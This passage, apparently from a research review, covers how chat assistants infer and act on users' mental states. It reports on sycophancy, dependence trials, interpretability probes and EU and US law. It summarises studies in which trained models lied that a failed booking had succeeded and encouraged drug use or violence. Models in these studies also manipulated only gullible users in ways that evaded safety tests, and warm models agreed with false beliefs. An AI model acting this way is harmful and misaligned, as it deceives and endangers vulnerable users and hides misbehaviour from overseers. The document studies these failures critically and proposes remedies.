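The two rewards share their first term, so they conflict only over wrong advice. Suppose the assistant estimates that the selective user trusts it highly, and that a counter-explanation would lower a_W from 40 to 30 percent and a_R from 90 to 88 percent. Her accuracy would rise by 1.6 percentage points and her acceptance would fall by 4.4. An assistant rewarded for accuracy should therefore show her the counter-explanation, while one rewarded for acceptance should withhold it.

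Developers may be tempted to optimise for user acceptance because they can observe it without knowing the right answer. The same is true of good ratings, long sessions and return visits. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes a similar problem in therapy and rehabilitation, where a robot that maximises engagement may keep to what patients find comfortable and avoid the harder work they need.

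### Warmth and flattery

Many developers train assistants to sound warm. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested how this affects accuracy. The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o make them warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then gave the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

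The warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often on average. The abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four tests ranged from 4.9 to 8.6. The gap also depended on what else the user wrote:

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.43 points |
| Question with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 points |
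| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question with a mistaken belief | 11 points |
| Question with a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

These figures come from several separate analyses, so small differences between rows mean little. In one example, a user who feels down says she thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects her, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. The warm model might also sympathise and agree with a shopkeeper who writes that sales have been dreadful and mistakenly says that a 20 percent rise should reverse her 20 percent price cut.

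Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so retraining alone does not explain the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models gave shorter answers, but a gap of 6.99 points remained after adjusting for length. With one exception, the warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would miss the problem.

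All five models date from 2024, and they were warm with everyone, whereas an adaptive assistant might become warmer only when it detects sadness. Merely instructing a model to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects. The result is still a concern for emotional adaptation, because sad users would receive the most warmth, and warmth reduced accuracy most for them.

Users may not notice the harm flattery does. According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a conflict with a flattering model became less willing to repair the conflict. The flattering model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Yet users rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would return. If an assistant estimated trust from ratings or return visits, its estimate would therefore rise as its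 advice got worse, much as in the "trust trap".

Flattery may also affect how people feel about their friends and family. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Those in the AI groups had twelve conversations about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, so that flattery could do harm.

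By the end, people who used the flattering version felt almost as well understood by the AI as by other people. The gap was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 for the neutral version. They were also slightly less satisfied with real social contact, rating it 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but this measure was exploratory and they spent no less time with others. Because both groups used an AI, these differences show the effect of flattery, not of using a chatbot at all.

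### Manipulation learned from feedback

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are attractive training data because they cost developers nothing. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model might learn from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, they trained the model towards replies with good ratings and away from replies with bad ones.

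In one task, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and rewarded it for supporting them, so it learned to encourage them.

Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy task so that only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users such encouragement and to behave properly with the rest. It identified the 2 percent by their descriptions, which implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when their descriptions differed from the others' in a way that did not suggest either trait.

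A simple calculation shows why targeting pays. Suppose sound replies earn an average rating of 0.7 from ordinary users and 0.3 from susceptible ones, while harmful replies earn 0.1 and 0.9:

- Sound replies for everyone: 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.692
- Harmful replies for everyone: 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116
- Harmful replies for susceptible users only: 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.704

A model that cannot tell susceptible users from others earns the most reward by treating everyone well. Once it can estimate who is susceptible, it earns more by harming them. The average rating rises by only 0.012, so a developer watching that number would see a slight improvement rather than a problem. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the targeting either.

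Williams and colleagues simulated the users in this experiment and designed the users' feedback to be exploitable. Later work found signs of the same incentive among real users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user left value judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

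In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe problems received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The study shows that training on ratings could reward the wrong replies, at least if the people who leave ratings are typical, but it does not show that such training had made Claude manipulative.

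### Trials on dependence

Dependence on a chatbot usually means feeling that one needs it and being distressed without it. In the best-known trial, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

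Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but so did time spent socialising. Every participant used a chatbot, so either change could have had another cause, such as holidays or the season. People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or growing loneliness may have led them to talk more.

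In the randomised comparisons, people assigned to either voice mode were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, at average levels of use. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than open-ended ones did.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled the chatbot's manner more precisely. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship. In their main trial, they randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

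In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Over the same period, participants grew sadder about their conversations ending, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was close to that level of warmth.

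For 23 percent of participants, sadness at parting from the chatbot increased while liking for it declined, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependence. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 among people who also discussed emotional topics. "Dependence" may be too strong, because much of the sadness appeared in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The chatbot's manner had no measurable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being.

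Neither trial shows that a model of the user causes dependence. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot had access to earlier conversations for one group, a survey-based profile for another, and no information about the user for a third. Participants' closeness to the chatbot depended more on repeated contact than on personalisation, although personalisation affected how they sought advice and shared information. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that memory of earlier chats had little effect on attachment. But these chatbots used facts about people's lives, and a system that estimated users' attachment and acted to increase it could have a larger effect.

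Evidence about longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered again. Sustained use for companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But the users had chosen to use the chatbot themselves, and some may have turned to it because their friendships were already fading. The researchers corrected statistically for the 63 percent who dropped out, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people left.

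### Beliefs that grow in conversation

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. A user mentions a suspicion, and a sycophantic chatbot treats it as reasonable. The user tends to notice and remember what supports her view, so she returns more certain. The chatbot bases its next reply partly on her more certain messages, so it supports the suspicion more strongly. If she also withdraws from friends, fewer people can contradict her.

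Most of this is argument, which Dohnány and colleagues base on known human biases, earlier research on sycophancy, press reports, and patients with emerging psychosis or mania whom two of them had seen in British clinics. They say that many aspects of the proposal are speculative and that nobody knows how common the process is.

Their own data come from 300 simulated conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both sides. The simulated user's colleagues had not invited her to lunch, and she wondered whether they were excluding her. The researchers varied how paranoid the user was and gave the chatbot one of six characters, from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Each extra point in a chatbot message predicted a rise of 0.374 points in the user's next message, and each extra point in a user message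 predicted a rise of 0.450 points in the chatbot's next message.

These numbers show mutual influence, but influence does not always lead to runaway growth. In a simple model of the loop, each side keeps a share k of its own previous level and also responds to the other. The paranoia then tends to change by this factor at each step:

k + √(0.374 × 0.450) = k + 0.41

The paranoia fades if k is 0.5, which gives a factor of 0.91, and grows if k is 0.7, which gives a factor of 1.11. A real person's k would depend on how firmly she holds a belief between messages, which can't be measured with a simulated user. The researchers also built some amplification into the simulation by instructing some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia.

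Sharma and colleagues found real conversations in which Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED", and some users acted on conspiracy theories it had validated. These cases show that a chatbot can strengthen a false belief, but not how often the user would have become as certain without it. Transluce also found in simulations that newer models are much less likely to reinforce delusions.

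### The cost of holding back

Stopping assistants from adapting to users' states is one response to these harms, but an assistant that ignores distress cannot respond to a crisis. Even assistants that recognise a crisis often leave out part of the referral. Dohnány and colleagues propose safeguards that tighten when a classifier detects signs of vulnerability. These safeguards need much the same information that Williams and colleagues' model used to select which users to manipulate.

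A cold manner can also hurt users. Kirk and colleagues let participants say goodbye to their chatbot at the end of the trial. Among those who did, 15.8 percent of people with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 percent for the other versions. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and used the chatbot more compulsively than heavy users of text. The neutral voice failed to offer support in 12.6 percent of its messages, and the engaging voice in 8.3 percent. Participants chose how much to talk, so the comparison between heavy users is only partly randomised.

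Some trials have found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who used a companion chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session, and on most days they were less lonely than a control group. The control group also became less lonely, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring, so the chatbot accounts for only part of the drop. The analysis also excluded anyone who missed a day.

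*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a longer trial that found neither benefit nor harm overall. Every day for 21 days, 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. The two groups did not differ in loneliness or in their relationships with people. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest one way to reconcile these trials, because warm versions improved people's mood straight after a conversation but the effect shrank over the month.

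### Changing what the training rewards

Apart from legal limits on manipulation, the most direct remedy is to reward assistants for something better than immediate approval. When answers can be marked right or wrong, a developer can reward accuracy, as Buçinca and colleagues did when their program learned which kind of help led to correct decisions. For advice, a developer can reward results that serve the user's own goal.

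Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this second approach on chatbots that recommended products, restaurants and courses. Ordinary feedback asks people to rate advice before they know how it will turn out, so their rating depends on a prediction that the chatbot can influence. Liang and colleagues instead had a language model simulate what would happen after the user's decision, and showed the result to the evaluator before asking for a rating. The two kinds of reward can be written as:

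immediate reward = Σ b(s) U(s)

hindsight reward = Σ P(s) U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, U(s) is its value to the user, and b(s) is the user's belief after the conversation. P(s) is the simulator's estimate, which it makes without using what the chatbot said.

Suppose the shopkeeper needs a printer that makes waterproof labels. A suitable printer is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one is worth −1. The model on offer has a 10 percent chance of being suitable, but the assistant persuades her that the chance is 90 percent. Her immediate rating reflects an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but her average rating with hindsight is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. An honest answer that led her to buy nothing would score 0, so honesty is the better strategy when she rates with hindsight.

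When Liang and colleagues trained a shopping assistant on immediate ratings, users' satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. The assistant told one customer that two televisions had the 8K resolution he wanted, when neither did. When it was trained on hindsight ratings instead, satisfaction and real value both rose, and it said that none of the televisions met his requirement. The hindsight version also did better on both measures in a study with real people.

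Language models supplied the ratings used in training, and the assistants were small models that developers have long since surpassed. Shopping is also an easy case because buyers soon find out whether a purchase suits them. A simulator would have more trouble predicting whether a month of flattering advice will make someone lose a friend.

Remedies that keep immediate approval as the reward have done worse. Williams and colleagues added safety examples to the training data, making up as much as three-quarters of it. The harmful behaviour barely decreased, but the model's scores on safety tests improved, which made it look safer than it was. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about its failures and started talking users out of their trips. Sharma and colleagues found that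 even a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave a higher score to the reply more likely to undermine the user's judgement.

Leaving the choice to users does not solve the problem either. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

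People may not later endorse a choice they made after three short exchanges. Over the month, Kirk and colleagues' participants came to like the relationship-seeking versions less and the cold ones more. A developer who used first-day ratings would therefore overestimate how much people want a chatbot that acts like a friend. Ratings after a month would correct some of this, but by then the assistant may have changed what the user wants.

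Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding models for accuracy and warmth together, or training them on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They leave open whether either method would preserve both qualities.

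## User control over inferred mental states, and the law

Only developers can change what an assistant is rewarded for, but users would have some protection if they could see, correct or switch off the assistant's inferences about them. If the software stores an estimate as text, such as a note that the user seems tired, a developer can display it. But a language model also forms estimates that exist only as patterns of activity inside the network, and a program has to decode these before anyone can read them.

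### Reading and changing a user model

As a language model reads a conversation, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. A probe is a simple classifier that estimates something about the user from these numbers. Researchers record h for many conversations with known labels, such as whether the user went to university, and fit a weight for each number:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

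Here w · h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the user went to university. Suppose h has only two numbers, 2 and 1, with weights of 0.8 and −0.5, and b is −0.1. The sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1, so p is 0.73.

The weights also show how to change the estimate. Subtracting twice the weights from h, which researchers call steering, gives 0.4 and 2 and lowers p to 0.31. If later layers use this information, the model's answer changes too.

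TalkTuner, a prototype that a team at Harvard University built in 2024, let users both see and change what a chatbot inferred about them. Its probes estimated a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model. A dashboard beside the chat displayed the estimates. Users could also pin a value, and the program steered the model to match it. In a small study, users appreciated the dashboard, which helped them notice biased answers and feel more in control.

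TalkTuner estimated users' demographic attributes, not their mood or trust. Demographic attributes are easier to show on a dashboard because they rarely change during a chat and the user knows the correct values.

The probes were 94 to 98 percent accurate, but they were tested on conversations in which language models played users with a given attribute. To check how much of this accuracy the text alone could explain, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on short runs of words and letters from the same conversations, without using a language model.

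| Attribute | TalkTuner's reading probe | TalkTuner's steering probe | Classifier using text alone | Always guessing the most common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 98% | 25% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 92% | 50% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 96% | 33% |

The reading probe had an advantage over the steering probe, because it ran after a prompt that asked the model about the user. Even so, all its scores were within the text classifier's margin of error. Garg therefore measures how much of the remaining room for improvement a probe fills:

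(probe accuracy − text accuracy) / (1 − text accuracy)

For gender, this is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25. Probes do much better on some other questions. One probe, trained on comparisons of numbers to recognise true statements, was 97 percent accurate on translations between Spanish and English. The text classifier was 49 percent accurate, so the same calculation gives (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94.

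TalkTuner's high scores don't settle whether the model represents its user, because the role-played users had written their attributes into the conversation. Steering is better evidence, because it changes the answer while the text stays the same, so a clue in the text can't explain the change. The TalkTuner team's follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), reported that the user model affected the output of every language model tested. But steering doesn't prove that a direction represents only one attribute. Changing "education" might also change the model's estimate of how formal the user is.

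### Trust on the dashboard

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to ordinary conversations and mental states. Its 13 attributes include trust in AI (sceptical or trusting) and perceived emotional state (neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad or excited).

The researchers gave a model a conversation and had it answer multiple-choice questions about the user. They trained one program to compress the model's internal activity into 128 numbers, and another to insert those numbers into a copy of the model that had not been given the conversation. Training continued until the copy gave nearly the same answers about the user as the original, which required the 128 numbers to carry whatever the original had inferred.

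The results support the suspicion about role-play. Probes trained on artificial cues, such as "I don't have much money", had F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar text but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where chance is about 0.34. Probes trained on the compressed numbers from natural conversations scored 0.66 to 0.68.

These scores measure how well a probe predicts the model's answers about the user. Holmov and colleagues did not check those answers with the users. The shopkeeper could learn from a perfect probe that the assistant classes her as a trusting person, which is useful to know, but she might not be one. The model's answers also varied somewhat with the wording of the question and the order of the options. On average, the model gave its most common answer to 72 to 78 percent of the versions of a question.

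Steering with the compressed numbers changed the targeted answer in 78 percent of tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Steering the full activity changed it in 21 percent, and a random change did so in 13 percent. On two other small models, steering with the compressed numbers worked in 44 and 51 percent of tests. Trust was among the easiest attributes to change.

On Llama, steering one attribute also flipped the answers about the others 37 percent of the time on average. The direction from sceptical to trusting was almost the same as those from adversarial to benign and from hostile to conversational, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. If the shopkeeper pins "sceptical" because she wants to see the worked sums, the assistant may also treat her as hostile. The link between distrust and bad intent may be weaker in ordinary use, because more than half of the conversations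 Holmov and colleagues used were adversarial prompts. A developer would need to check for such links before offering a control for trust.

A dashboard would also have to distinguish inferences about the user from defaults. These models' activity represented the average user as a middle-income European man who was emotionally neutral and meant no harm, though the models were confident only that he meant no harm. If the shopkeeper had typed only one line about prices, a display reading "neutral" might show this default rather than anything inferred about her.

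Probes can only estimate attributes that somebody chose in advance. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) instead train a decoder to answer questions about another model's internal activity. A user could ask the decoder an open question, such as what the assistant assumes about her, but it could get the answer wrong.

### Three meanings of "the user's emotion"

The emotion a text expresses, the emotion a model attributes to the user and the emotion she reports can all differ. For example, "My supplier has let me down again, how funny" contains a cheerful word, but a model may infer that the writer is angry, while she would say she is tired. A mood dashboard should show the emotion the model attributes to the user, so that she can compare it with how she feels. However, most research on emotion inside language models is about the emotion a text expresses.

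Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used Reddit comments that outside raters had labelled by emotion. In 36 of the 42 layers of the model Gemma-2-9B, the arrangement of emotions significantly matched people's ratings of emotion words on the negative–positive and calm–excited scales. Classifiers could usually tell two emotions apart from the model's activity, with average accuracy above 90 percent. But Choi and Weber trained these classifiers only on the comments that the model had labelled correctly when asked, about 19 percent of the total. The model's well-organised representation of emotions therefore doesn't mean that it usually picks the right one.

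*Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) found similar directions for emotions across eight datasets in several languages. Here too, the datasets' labels described the texts. Probes using these directions were only 39 to 47 percent accurate on average.

The most detailed study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced. Anthropic researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. The result is an emotion vector, a direction that indicates how active that emotion concept is at a given point in a text.

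These vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that he felt great after taking Tylenol and wanted more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers while the model was still reading the message. The user was cheerful, so the vector reflected how dangerous the situation was. A dashboard that showed "terrified" as his mood would have been wrong, although a warning about the danger would have been useful.

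Sofroniew and colleagues also found separate directions for the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. The "present speaker" direction represents the user's emotion while the model processes her message, and the assistant's during the reply. This makes it difficult to pin the user's inferred mood. Increasing "calm" along this direction during the reply would probably make the assistant sound calmer without changing what the model infers about the user. The "other speaker" direction is a better candidate, but it seems to include how the present speaker might react to the other's emotion.

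Most of these vectors track the emotion relevant at each point in the text, so they rise and fall from phrase to phrase. To find a lasting mood, the researchers trained a probe on dialogues in which characters showed, hid or did not mention an emotion. The probe picked the right one of 15 emotions 39 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7 percent by chance. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The model may still keep track of a mood by looking back at earlier messages, but a dashboard would have no single reading to display as the user's mood.

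Steering a model's emotion representations can also damage the text it writes. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), an outside classifier detected the intended change of emotion in 37 of 40 cases. But stronger steering made some models repeat themselves or produce garbled text.

None of these studies compared a model's internal activity with what users said they felt. Such a comparison should include a text-only classifier, since a good score might otherwise come from words such as "furious".

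### Telling users, and letting them object

Users can object to an estimate only if they know about it. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, tested how people react to seeing such inferences. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users judged 215 inferences that a program had drawn from their chat histories. The program extracted facts from messages, then inferred things the user had not said, and linked each inference to its evidence. In the paper's example, a woman with a fever asks for help with a sick-leave email and offers to finish some work that night. The program infers, with 78 percent confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while ill.

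Participants were more curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of these inferences were wrong or distorted. Others were accurate, but participants wanted them hidden or saw no reason for the system to have them. Participants wanted wrong inferences corrected or removed, while some accepted accurate ones as long as others could not use them. They were generally comfortable with inferences being used by the company that runs the assistant, but much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using them.

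The sample was small, and the people most worried about privacy may have been unwilling to share their chats. The researchers' program made the inferences, and ChatGPT may not have made the same ones. Still, the reactions suggest that a single on-off switch is too crude. The shopkeeper might let the assistant shorten an answer when it infers that she is tired, but not let a lender see that inference.

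Monteiro and colleagues distinguish memory, which holds facts extracted from what a user wrote, from inference, which goes beyond those facts. Major assistants now offer controls mainly for memory. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users read and delete stored memories, and have temporary or incognito chats that do not add to them. Deleting the memory "runs a shop" removes that fact, but the model can infer it again from the user's next question about stock. These controls also don't show what the model infers while writing a reply.

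The same problem limits a promise to discard mood estimates after each session. The promise would stop a company from building up a record of the user's bad days, but if the company keeps the conversations, it can recreate the estimates at any time. To be effective, the promise must also cover deleting the messages, or at least bar the company from analysing them again to estimate mood.

An off switch needs outside checks as well. A developer could train an assistant never to mention a user's mood, but its estimate of that mood might still influence its replies. Holmov and colleagues warn that such training could make the user model harder to inspect. An auditor could test the switch by sending the same request in a calm and an upset conversation and comparing the replies. If they differ in ways that the facts of the two conversations don't explain, the switch has hidden the estimate without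 stopping the assistant from using it.

Letting users correct an assistant's estimate of their mental state has a drawback when they are wrong about themselves. An exhausted user may insist that she is fine and ask for the long answer. If she is asking about shop prices, that is her decision to make. An off switch for suicide-risk detection is harder to defend, because people in danger may be the most likely to use it. A developer could separate the two by always running a crisis detector, used only for safety measures, and making the mood estimate for everything else optional.

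### European rules

The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Such data come from a person's body or behaviour, such as their face or voice. The Act bans these systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, organisations that use them must tell the people affected.

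In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission explains that the rules on emotion recognition cover emotions inferred from biometric data, which includes the way someone types but not the content of what they write. An assistant can therefore estimate the shopkeeper's anger from a message saying she is furious without triggering the rules, but they apply if it uses her voice or the rhythm of her keystrokes.

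The Act's introductory text also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Its examples of emotions include sadness, anger and satisfaction, but not trust or mental load. Most of the estimates in research on adaptive assistants would therefore fall outside these rules, even though a company could use them in much the same ways as estimates of emotions.

Two other bans apply regardless of the data source. One covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The other covers exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation. Both require significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it. Both cover unintended effects as well as intended ones, which matters for chatbots that learn manipulation from user ratings without being designed to.

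A chatbot that encouraged susceptible users to take drugs could well fall under the first ban. An assistant that sold a tired shopkeeper the wrong printer probably would not, because the harm is too small. The second ban does not list tiredness or gullibility as vulnerabilities, so it would not help her unless she was also, for example, in severe financial difficulty.

Data protection law gives users some control over inferences about their mental states. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers inferences about identifiable people and gives them the right to see their data, have errors corrected and, in many cases, have the data deleted. It usually allows the use of health data, including data about mental health, only with the person's explicit consent or under another specific exception.

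Under EU law, information can count as health data even if it is uncertain or doesn't come from a doctor. In the *Lindenapotheke* case (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even when the medicine is only probably for the customer. By the same reasoning, a stored estimate that a user is probably suicidal or depressed would be health data, though it is less clear whether a note that she was annoyed on a particular day would be.

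It is also unclear how these rights would work for an estimate that exists only as activity inside a neural network and disappears after the reply. A company can hand over or delete a stored score, but it would need something like a probe to find an estimate it never stored.

### American rules and the suit against OpenAI

In the United States, the most relevant rules are state laws on companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering users, asking them unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. Its definition of emotional recognition algorithms includes text analysis, which the EU's definition leaves out. But the law does not ban such analysis or give users a right to refuse it. Operators must have a way to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, and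 must remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a human.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, with exceptions such as customer-service bots. Operators must have a published protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts, and every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking. People harmed by a violation can sue.

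Both laws therefore require companies to estimate one mental state, which limits how much of this inference users can switch off. Neither gives users the right to see or correct the estimate. By contrast, a 2025 Illinois law forbids licensed therapists to let AI detect clients' emotions or mental states, though it does not stop a general assistant from doing so in an ordinary chat.

State officials can also use broader laws against companies whose assistants respond badly to distress. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026; Florida had sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or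 failed to discourage them. OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.
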